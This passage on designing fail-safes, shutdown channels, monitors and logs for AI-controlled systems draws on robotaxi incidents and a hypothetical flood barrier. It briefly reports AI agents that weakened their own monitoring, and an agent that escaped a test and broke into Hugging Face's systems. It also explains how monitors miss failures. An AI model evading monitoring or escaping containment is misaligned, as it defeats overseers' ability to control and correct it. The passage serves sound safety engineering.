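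Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, explained the second movement in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The collision software chose a response partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The pedestrian was on the ground and mostly out of view of the laser sensors, so the software recorded a side impact and made the car pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but an error in its map made the software reject the spot.

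Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The pull-over that caused the harm was a deliberate safety feature. The car stopped only because the pedestrian's body made its wheels turn unevenly, which put it into a degraded state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the industry's reliance on a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue a trip. The risk in this state may not be minimal. Pulling over usually makes a stopped car safer, but after a collision the car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Remote assistants connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, while it was still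 pulling over, so a short wait would have let a person decide. Koopman suggests that the designers may have favoured moving because of public anger over earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, the reaction to one bad fallback helped to produce another.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and the company's cars had driven a little over five million. Experience alone would probably not have revealed the problem in time, but someone could have found it without any driving by considering whether a car should pull over when a person is under it.

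### Waymo, December 2025, and later cases

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble by standing still during a power cut in San Francisco. A fire at a substation had cut the power to about 30% of the city and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars stood waiting in the road.

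San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure may count stops instead of separate cars, since Fortune (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. The SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation. At a city hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers the company had for each car, so outsiders cannot tell how far short its capacity fell.

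Passing control to a person works only while enough people are free. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and five remote workers, who can each answer 60 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once in ten hours, and the workers can easily handle the 100 requests an hour. In a power cut, each moving car meets a dark traffic signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in ten signals. The fleet initially makes 1,200 requests an hour, but the workers can answer only 300. After an hour, about half the cars are waiting in the road for help.

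The power cut also threatened the link to the remote workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that without a wireless link the cars could have received no help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, and argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not may not deserve to be classed as highly automated. The hypothetical barrier could also lose access to help, because the storm that brings the surge may cut the power and block the staff's road.

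Stopping has since caused trouble elsewhere. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) described minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. A sudden stop may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on an expressway, and a hundred cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city.

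A stationary car still needs power. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that, over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars idled in San Francisco gridlock until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours. A designer who chooses "stop and wait" as the safe state has to know how long the equipment can wait and who will retrieve it.

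### When to intervene

A fail-safe also needs a rule for when to act. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the AI has a fault that will cause harm if it continues. Continuing then has an expected harm of *p* times the harm of continuing. Stopping prevents that harm, but there is a probability of 1 − *p* that nothing was wrong, in which case the stop is a false trip and causes some harm of its own. The fail-safe should therefore intervene when

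*p* × (harm of continuing) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of stopping).

This means *p* must exceed the harm of a needless stop divided by the sum of the two harms. If continuing with a fault would cause 100 units of harm and a needless stop would cause 2, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%.

The rule assumes that stopping does no harm when the fault is real, but it often does. If a necessary stop would still cause 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 4%. If the fallback would do at least as much harm as the fault, no value of *p* justifies using it. This was true of the Cruise car once it had stopped with a person underneath, because its fallback was to pull over, which was far worse than staying where it was.

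At the hypothetical barrier, the harms depend on the sea and the river. In a surge with the river at an ordinary level, a faulty AI left in control might cause 100 units of harm and a needless switch to the simpler channel 2, as above. If the river is in flood during the surge, a needless switch might keep the gates shut too long and cause 30 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 23%. On a calm day, a faulty AI might cause only 1 unit of harm before someone noticed, while a needless closure would still cause 2 by delaying ships, so the threshold is 67%. A single fixed threshold would trigger the switch too often on calm days or too late in a storm. These figures measure flooded streets and delayed ships on one scale, and the barrier's owner has to be willing to defend that choice in public.

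A third option, if there is time, is to wait for better evidence. The Dutch water authority Noorderzijlvest's *announced closure of Delfzijl coupures will NOT go ahead* records a planned closure of gaps in a dyke that the authority called off the same morning, after the forecast fell to 2.85 metres, below its 3.00-metre trigger. A car about to hit someone has no time to wait, but a barrier with a day's warning often does, provided that it can still close its gates in time.

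### Why the probability of a fault is hard to know

An engineer can estimate *p* for a common pump by counting failures among thousands of similar pumps. An AI in an unfamiliar situation has no such record. For example, its training data and years of service may never have included a storm from an unusual direction combined with melting snow and a broken gauge.

Designers can at least try to detect that the situation is unfamiliar. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers following the automotive standard ISO 21448 define the conditions in which the system should work, detect when it has left them, and trigger a fallback. The survey covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and finds that all four fields lack safety guarantees for inputs that differ from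 those the AI learned from. Detecting an unfamiliar input does not give a value for *p* either, since the AI may handle it well.

The AI's output may give no sign of trouble. The Cruise software classed the impact as a side impact and acted on that, without flagging uncertainty or waiting for help. Surprises may also continue as a system gains experience. In August 2026, when Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for.

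More data reduces some of this uncertainty. Werling and colleagues separate chance events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, from ignorance about how well the system performs, which engineers can reduce by testing. They also accept that no amount of testing can guarantee that a car will detect pedestrians well enough in every new combination of conditions. Data for the hypothetical barrier would accumulate slowly, with about one dangerous high water a year.

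Even with a monitor watching the AI, the right decision depends on how often the AI goes wrong, which nobody knows. Suppose a monitor checks the hypothetical barrier's AI every hour and raises an alarm in 99% of the hours with a fault and 1% of the hours without one. If the AI is faulty in one hour out of 10,000, *p* is only about 1% after an alarm, because almost all the alarms are false. If it is faulty in one hour out of 1,000, *p* is about 9%. With a threshold of 2%, the fail-safe should ignore the alarm in the first case and act on it in the second.

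### False trips and the temptation to bypass

The monitor in this example would raise about 88 false alarms a year and detect a real fault in less than one hour a year. Even a well-chosen threshold produces many false trips. When *p* is exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 interventions are unnecessary, but they are still justified under the rule because a missed fault is so much worse.

False trips can also be dangerous in themselves, because a needless stop on a busy road makes a rear-end collision more likely. Transport Canada published a recall of Ford Escapes in which a badly aligned radar could detect obstacles that were not there and make the car brake suddenly. According to the recall record *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise had to correct software that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

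Frequent calls to action wear down a barrier's staff too. Prins (2025) studied the Ramspol barrier, an inflatable Dutch dam that its operators prepare in steps as the water passes fixed levels, and found that the procedure disrupts shipping and places a heavy burden on the team. Operators in this position have a reason to switch off a protection channel that keeps tripping. They feel the effects of every false trip at once, in angry ship captains and lost sleep, while the danger of a bypass stays hidden until the protection is needed, and each uneventful week makes the bypass look more reasonable.

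Bypassing a fail-safe for even a few days a year can make it miss its reliability target. If staff at the hypothetical barrier bypass the channel for four days a year, and high waters are no more or less likely on those days, the bypass alone adds about 1.1 percentage points to the PFD, eleven times the target of 1 in 1,000. Even if the channel never failed otherwise, staff would have to keep bypasses under nine hours a year to meet the target. The true figure could be worse, because storms shake sensors and cause false trips, so staff may be most tempted to bypass the channel when they need it.

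Raising the threshold reduces false trips but makes the system miss more faults. Werling and colleagues describe a better compromise, in which a system acts only if at least two of three sensors agree. One faulty sensor then can't cause a false reaction or prevent a necessary one. If three independent monitors at the hypothetical barrier each raised a false alarm in 1% of hours, at least two would raise one in the same hour about 0.03% of the time, or roughly three times a year, compared with 88 for a single monitor. This gain depends on the monitors being independent, because three copies of one monitor could all misread the same unusual storm.

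### How a safe state goes out of date

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they worked in smaller power cuts. By December 2025 the fleet had become too large for them. The company has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. A fallback can fail in this way without any change to its design, because more equipment comes to rely on it.

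People also come to rely on the system. Smith recalls that in 2024 a US government advisory committee recommended that planners study how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations. If most residents of a city gave up driving, stopping every robotaxi in an emergency would trap people who once could have driven themselves out. At the hypothetical barrier, the port might schedule ships around the AI's precise closures, and the town might build on lower ground. Stopping the AI would then do more harm than it would have in the first year.

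Operators' skill at manual control declines at the same time. Rijkswaterstaat's Eastern Scheldt team trains regularly, and its adviser Marc Walraven describes a real closure as an ideal chance to practise in storm conditions. If an AI handles every closure, the team loses those chances.

Suppose that stopping the AI in a surge means handing control to staff. In the first year, a needless handover causes 2 units of harm and a necessary one causes none, so the trigger rule sets the threshold for a handover at a 2% chance of a fault. Thirty years later, the staff are out of practice and the port depends on the AI, so a needless handover causes 20 units of harm and a necessary one causes 50. The threshold is now 29%, and an owner who follows the rule correctly would leave a suspect AI in charge of the gates until a fault was that likely. Regular storm closures by hand would keep the threshold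 lower, though some would be less precise than the AI's. The owner would have to repeat the whole analysis at intervals to find out whether these closures were enough.

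## Building a shutdown path that does not depend on the AI

The fallback sequence for the hypothetical barrier works only if the protection channel keeps working when the AI fails. Two design principles in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) apply here. No single failure should bring down the system, and no common cause should disable both the main channel and its supervisor. Common causes are often ordinary events. A blown fuse or one technician's mistake can stop two computers even if they came from different suppliers and run different programs.

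### From the water gauge to the gates

At the hypothetical barrier, the path begins with water gauges on both sides of the gates. If the AI and the protection channel read the same gauge and weed blocks its inlet, both will wrongly register a calm sea. The channel needs its own gauges, preferably of another kind, such as radar above the water if the AI uses pressure sensors below it. Nuclear plants commonly take a similar approach, with protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009, *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). The AI may receive a copy of the channel's readings if the link carries data only from the channel to the AI.

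The shutdown channel needs its own cables to carry readings from its gauges to its computer, because on a shared network a broken switch or a flood of messages from the AI's computer could cut it off from them. It also needs its own clock to judge how old a reading is and how long the gates have been moving. If both computers took the time from one server and that server's clock jumped back an hour, both could accept old readings as fresh. The channel can still record the shared time, without acting on it, so that investigators can later compare both logs on one time scale.

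Shared code is harder to see. Suppose both programs use the same routine to convert gauge readings into heights above the reference level, and the routine is wrong by half a metre. The two results would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The channel therefore needs separately written software, or none at all if relays can do the job.

Separate credentials matter as much as separate cables, because any account that can log in to the channel may be able to disable it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that relying on adjustments to an AI model to keep it safe is like having a fox guard the henhouse. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An AI should therefore have no authority over its fail-safe. At the hypothetical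 barrier, the AI's accounts should not be able to change the channel's limits, silence its alarms or install its software. Staff could make such changes only at the channel's own cabinet, with a physical key.

People can also be a common cause of failure. A technician who misreads the manual may set the gauges on both systems wrongly on the same afternoon. Separate maintenance teams are the best protection, but a small agency with only one specialist can still service the two systems some weeks apart and have someone else check the settings.

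The channel can have its own motors, generator and fuel tank, but it cannot be fully independent of the AI because the hypothetical barrier has only one set of gates. A bent hinge would prevent both the AI and the channel from moving them. The owner has to count such faults in the channel's PFD and cannot remove them by buying another computer.

### Circuits that need energy to leave the AI in control

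A *watchdog timer* is a small circuit that counts down and triggers a preset action if it reaches zero. The program it monitors must keep restarting the count. At the hypothetical barrier, the AI's computer might restart a two-second timer every second. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and the protection channel takes control of the gates. The timer also needs its own clock, because if it shared the computer's clock, a clock failure that froze the computer would freeze the timer as well.

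It is better to restart the watchdog timer only after the program has read fresh data, made its calculation and sent a command, because a background routine may go on restarting it long after the part that calculates gate positions has stopped. Some timers also treat an early restart as a fault, since a program stuck in a short loop may send restarts too fast. Even a good watchdog detects only missing or mistimed restarts. It would probably not have helped the pedestrian under the Cruise car, because the car's software was running without a fault.

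The timer can act through a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. While current flows through the magnet, the AI stays connected to the gate motors. When the timer runs out, it cuts the current, a spring opens the switch and the AI loses control. A broken wire, a flat battery or a burnt-out magnet has the same effect. Engineers call this *de-energise to trip*, and it works like the train's air brake, with current in place of air. Most faults in the circuit are noticed at once because they disconnect the AI. If the circuit needed current to disconnect the AI, a broken wire could go unnoticed for years, until someone needed the switch.

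Some dangerous faults remain. For example, the switch contacts can weld together, so designers often put two relays in series. The method also causes false trips, because every loose connection takes control away from the AI.

The hypothetical barrier can use this principle to disconnect the AI but not to move the gates, because no gate position is always safe. The part of the channel that moves the gates needs power to work, so it depends on batteries and a generator, whose faults can stay dormant.

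### Ways to arrange the channels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, suggests three patterns, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Designers can combine them.

One option is a backup built without AI. When a detector finds a fault, a conventional controller takes over or the system takes a harmless default action. Engineers can analyse the backup with established methods, but it does nothing if the detector misses the fault. At the hypothetical barrier, the backup must also be able to operate the gates through a whole storm, including reopening them at low tide.

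A supervisor can limit the AI's outputs without determining whether the AI is faulty, which avoids some of the difficulty of detection. The AI keeps control, but the supervisor blocks any command outside a safe range, such as opening the gates while the sea is higher than the river. Because the AI could also fail by doing nothing as the water rises, the supervisor needs a limit on inaction and the power to close the gates itself.

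The remaining pattern in TR 5469 uses several models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. The system can then correct one model's isolated mistake and keep running. The pattern is less useful the more often the models make the same mistake, which is a serious weakness if they learned from the same data.

Designers of automated cars also use one channel to drive, another to check it and a third to take over. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that the simpler pair of a "doer" and a "checker" depends on an ideal monitor. Its design adds a safety channel of a different kind and several monitoring techniques, so the car can keep operating if a monitor fails.

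*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares how well such designs keep a car moving. In its tests, every design except a single unchecked channel could identify a dangerous planned path. A basic design with a checker and a fallback ended the journey whenever the checker predicted a collision. A more elaborate one merged both channels' views of the free space ahead, so it could continue when the main channel had missed or misplaced an object, but it had to stop when the main channel planned an unsafe path. The Safety Shell with three channels matched the speeds of the two-channel version, although its third channel was slow and cautious. Halting partway is not safe for the hypothetical barrier, so its checker needs a fallback that can finish the closure.

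### Keeping the AI outside the safety function

TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role in relation to the *safety function*, the task that brings about or maintains the safe state. At the hypothetical barrier, the protection channel performs this function. Flehmig and colleagues describe six *usage levels*. At level A1, the AI is in the safety system and makes automatic decisions. At level D, it is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

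The report sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and review class I fully, class II partly, and class III not at all. An AI at level D avoids much of this problem because conventional equipment provides the safety, and existing standards can cover that equipment. ISO/IEC notes that some safety standards forbid AI in safety functions.

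Flehmig and colleagues' paper of October 2026 gives an example of level D. Their AI warns of leaks while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, which can burn once it reaches 4% of the air. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the sensors detect that limit. Before that point, the AI estimates the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of error. It can advise the operators to slow the fuelling or turn on ventilation, but it cannot do either itself. Hand-written rules reject missing or frozen readings, and a monitor flags situations unlike the training data.

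The test results support this cautious role. On experiments not used to train the AI, forecasts based on the AI's own estimate of the leak rate were wrong by about 2.5 percentage points on average. That is far too inaccurate for a shutdown that must act at 4%. It may be good enough for a warning, since needless ventilation does little harm and the shutdown does not rely on the forecast. The data came from experiments in a 5.8-metre test channel and simulations of them, so performance aboard a ship is still unknown.

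The AI and the shutdown system share sensors, which belong to the shutdown system. The AI gets a copy of their readings. The copying need not disturb the shutdown, but sensors that read too low would mislead both systems. The shutdown system could then miss a leak, and the operators could lose their early warning of it.

Level D would be harder to claim at the hypothetical barrier because its AI moves the gates, so a bad command can create the danger that the channel has to handle. The builders would have to show that no command from the AI could stop the channel from taking over or put the gates where the channel could no longer move them in time.

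### How often one channel or two would fail

Suppose the hypothetical channel develops dangerous hidden faults at a constant rate λ, and its staff test it every *T* hours and repair what they find. Just after a test, the channel works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is about λ × *t*, provided this is small. The chance rises in a straight line to λ × *T* just before the next test. Since a high water can come at any point between tests, the average matters, and it is half the final value:

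average PFD ≈ λ × *T* ÷ 2

With one dangerous hidden fault per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (once a year), the average PFD is about 4.4 in 1,000. That is more than four times the target of 1 in 1,000, even though the fault rate is only one in 114 years of running. Over 40 yearly high waters, the chance of at least one failure would be about 16%. The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but real tests miss some.

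Now suppose the owner adds another channel with the same failure rate and tests both on the same day, and either can close the gates alone. If their failures were independent, the chance that both were down after *t* hours would be (λ × *t*)², which averages (λ × *T*)² ÷ 3 between tests. The pair's PFD would be about 2.6 in 100,000. But suppose 10% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. Engineers call this share the *beta factor*. The calculation then has an independent part and a common part:

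(0.9 × λ × *T*)² ÷ 3 + 0.1 × λ × *T* ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

The pair fails in about 4.6 of 10,000 demands, and common causes account for about 95% of those failures. It fails almost ten times less often than one channel, but about 18 times as often as a pair whose channels failed independently.

IEC 61508 groups such figures into four bands, called safety integrity levels. The table shows the bands for low demand mode beside the hourly bands that *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists for railways.

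| Level | Average PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ |

The hypothetical single channel falls in the band for level 2, and the pair falls in the band for level 3. If rising seas pushed the barrier out of low demand mode, the hourly column would apply. The pair has a rate of about 1.1 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, so it would drop to level 2 with no change in the equipment.

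Varying the design shows where an owner's money would do most good.

| Hypothetical design | Average PFD per 10,000 demands | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 44 | Level 2 |
| Two channels, 10% common cause | 4.6 | Level 3 |
| Three channels, any one can act, 10% common cause | 4.4 | Level 3 |
| Three channels, two must agree, 10% common cause | 5.0 | Level 3 |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 2.4 | Level 3 |
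| Two channels, 30% common cause | 13 | Level 2 |
| Two channels, 10% common cause, monthly test | 0.4 | Level 4 |

Adding a third channel barely improves the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the same common causes disable all three, although requiring two of the three to agree still reduces false trips. Halving the common causes lowers the PFD much more, and monthly testing lowers it further than that, at least if the tests are as good as the formula assumes.

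The beta factor depends partly on judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control in nuclear plants, uses a method in which assessors grade a design in eight categories and add up the points. The resulting beta factor ranges from 0.001 for the best grades in every category to 0.3 for the worst. For the hypothetical pair, the PFD would range from 0.3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. A generous assessor could raise the design's rating by two levels, so the owner should ask to see the reasons for every grade.

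*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) makes clear that the whole calculation covers only random hardware faults. A safety integrity level also requires a disciplined development process to prevent design errors, so a good PFD is not enough to earn the level. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why failure rates work poorly for software. A program fails because of a design flaw that remains until someone changes the program, whereas a pump wears out at random. Khlaaf argues that AI fits these methods even less well.

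For this reason an engineer cannot look up a λ for the AI and put it into the formula, and test accuracy is no substitute. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, report that the usual target for AI models is 80% to 99% accuracy, well short of what the levels require, and that railways therefore keep AI out of safety-critical functions. Even if 99% accuracy meant one failure in 100 demands, it would only reach the edge of level 2. A model's accuracy also mostly reflects ordinary cases, whereas a protection channel has to work in rare ones.

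### Why different designs still fail together

Two channels that run the same program share all its design faults. Having different teams write different programs only partly solves this, because the programs can still fail in the same cases, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986. They had 27 programmers independently write their own versions of a missile-defence program and ran a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

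Littlewood and Rushby explain this by the fact that some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of high waters are unusual, and each of two programs fails only in 10% of the unusual ones. Each then has a PFD of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently within the unusual cases, both fail in 1% of them, or 1 in 10,000 high waters overall. Multiplying the two PFDs would give 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too low. When one program fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

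AI-written programs show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They requested 69 programs, using different agents, models and programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a great deal. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for voting groups of three, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed.

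Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covered 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that figure fell from 44% to below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. In the hypothetical barrier, if one coding assistant helped to write both the AI's control software and the protection channel, the two could share a fault even though no one had copied any code.

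Language models often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this may be because certain wrong answers are more tempting. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so buying the best model from each of three suppliers may not give much diversity.

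Deliberately choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers and formed groups of five from the most varied. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other equally capable groups.

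None of these studies tested AI that controls physical equipment, but the same concern applies. Three flood models trained on the same sixty years of gauge records could all underestimate the first storm of a kind missing from those records, in which case a vote among them would not correct the error.

An assessor who is unsure whether two channels fail independently can still put a bound on how often both will fail. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider two channels that each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 1,000. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. The worst case for the remaining 10% is that they always fail together, so the pair's PFD is at most about 0.9 × 1 in a million plus 0.1 × 1 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 10,000.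 After 2,000 demands without a failure, the bound improves to about 1 in 50,000. The hypothetical barrier would take 2,000 years to face that many high waters, so the evidence would have to come from realistic simulated demands.

A very simple shutdown channel can avoid some of these problems. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and had to reach a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software was free of faults, but the hard-wired system might be. Littlewood and Rushby prove that, for design faults, the combined PFD is no worse than the complex channel's PFD multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has any fault at all. The two can be multiplied because whether the simple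 channel contains a fault does not depend on how hard a particular demand is. Both numbers must be known, though, and in practice an assessor's doubts about them may be linked.

For the hypothetical barrier, suppose the AI mishandles 1 in 10 high waters and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has a design fault. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, not counting hardware failures. If the owner assumes that the AI always fails, the bound rises to 1 in 100. The owner must then either find better evidence that the simple channel is free of faults or rely on the AI's good behaviour, which is much harder to prove.

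### Can a simple channel judge a complex AI?

A reasonable objection to any design that lets a simpler system overrule the AI is that it may replace a good decision with a crude one. An AI at the barrier might weigh hundreds of forecasts, and a channel with a few gauges cannot check whether the AI has weighed them well.

However, the channel only needs to detect whether the town is about to flood, which it can do without judging the AI's reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby note that operators can protect a reactor core with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without modelling everything inside it. They call the safe region a *viability domain* and recommend simple guards to keep the system within it. At the hypothetical barrier, the domain could be limits on the water level on each side and on how late the gates may start to close. A gauge can check these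 whatever the AI has calculated. A rule about physical events can be just as simple, such as one that keeps a car still after any collision, wherever the impact was.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) used a driving simulator to test how well a simple rule could catch the failures of an AI that detects pedestrians. Their monitor required the AI to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres steadily and with high confidence. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the AI failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, although a sample this small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. The researchers judged the AI largely by the same rule that the monitor enforced, so the monitor would probably do worse on failures that nobody had thought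 to write a rule for.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the AI had confidently classed a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the AI must never label a real pedestrian a statue. But a monitor on the road could enforce that rule only if it had some other way to tell that the object was a pedestrian, such as a heat sensor.

The hypothetical channel would have the same limitation. It would detect gates that were still open in a rising sea, but not an AI that closed them twenty minutes later each year while staying within the limits, or one that slowly wore out a hinge with needless small movements. Tighter limits would reveal some of these errors sooner but cause more false trips. The rest have to be found through inspections and study of the AI's records.

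## Deciding what to record and who may read it

Records can reveal slow changes that the hypothetical barrier's protection channel misses, such as gates that close slightly later each year. The builders have to decide what to record before the first storm, because nobody can later measure a water level that went unrecorded. One way to decide is to imagine an investigation late in the barrier's life and list the records the investigators would need.

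Suppose the barrier enters service in January 2030. In February 2054, its 25th year, the gates close late and the sea floods some streets. The people who bought the AI have retired and the supplier has new owners, so the investigators have to rely almost entirely on the log.

### Working back from an investigation

The investigators first need to put events in order, but the AI, the protection channel and the port may each use a different clock. If the AI's clock ran three minutes fast, its command to close could appear to follow a warning that was actually sent after it. Each record therefore needs to include the time, its source and its likely error.

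The records also need to include the inputs exactly as the AI received them, with the age of each reading and a note of any that were missing. Water levels corrected a week later would show how high the water was, but not what information the AI had at the time.

The record should contain hashes of both the model and its settings. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. A version number is not enough to identify the AI, because a supplier can change a file and keep its name. The settings need a hash too, since a new closing level could matter as much as a new model.

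Some AI systems make *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs, such as a forecasting service. The reply can determine the outcome, so the record needs to include the request, the reply and the time of each. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent had taken over several days. Even over a full week, that would average nearly two actions a minute, so a snapshot every minute would have missed many of them.

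The AI's output and the resulting action need separate fields because they can differ. The AI may decide to close the gates but the protection channel may block the command, or the motors may run while a gate sticks. Investigators also need to know the state of the protection channel at that moment, including any bypass. The record should show who approved or overrode the decision, and what authority the AI had if nobody did.

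The table shows one record from the hypothetical storm.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 12,670,691 |
| Time | 3 February 2054, 02:10:00 UTC |
| Clock source | Satellite time, error under 5 milliseconds; protection channel's clock reads 02:10:01 |
| Inputs | Sea 1.62 m (4 seconds old); river 0.71 m (3 seconds old); river flow 1,150 m³ per second; national forecast issued at 00:00, peak 3.1 m at 06:30; radar detects one inbound ship |
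| Model and settings | Model 7.2, hash 9f3c…; settings file 41, hash 02be…, in force since 12 October 2053 |
| Tool calls | 02:09:41, surge forecast requested, reply after 6 seconds: peak 3.0 m at 06:40; 02:09:50, ship-traffic service asked for the ship's position, no reply |
| Output | Close now; estimated chance of the sea passing 3.00 m: 71% |
| Action taken | No command sent to motors; gates measured fully open |
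| State of the fail-safe | Protection channel in service, no bypass; own sea gauge 1.94 m; last proof test 9 September 2053 |
| Human approvals and overrides | 02:06, operator 17 held the closure until 02:30 for the inbound ship, under operating rule 12 |
| AI's authority | Agency order of 2 May 2051, expires 2 May 2056 |

These entries take up only a few kilobytes. Adding the full forecast, the raw readings since the previous record and any text the AI wrote while working could bring the total to 200 kB.

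The operator's hold explains why the gates were still open at 02:10. But the AI's gauge reads 32 centimetres lower than the channel's. If the sea is rising by 40 centimetres an hour, an AI that relies on the lower reading will overestimate how much time it has by 48 minutes. Investigators cannot tell from the record alone which gauge is wrong. They would have to trace both readings back to the day they diverged and find out who had worked on the gauges that week.

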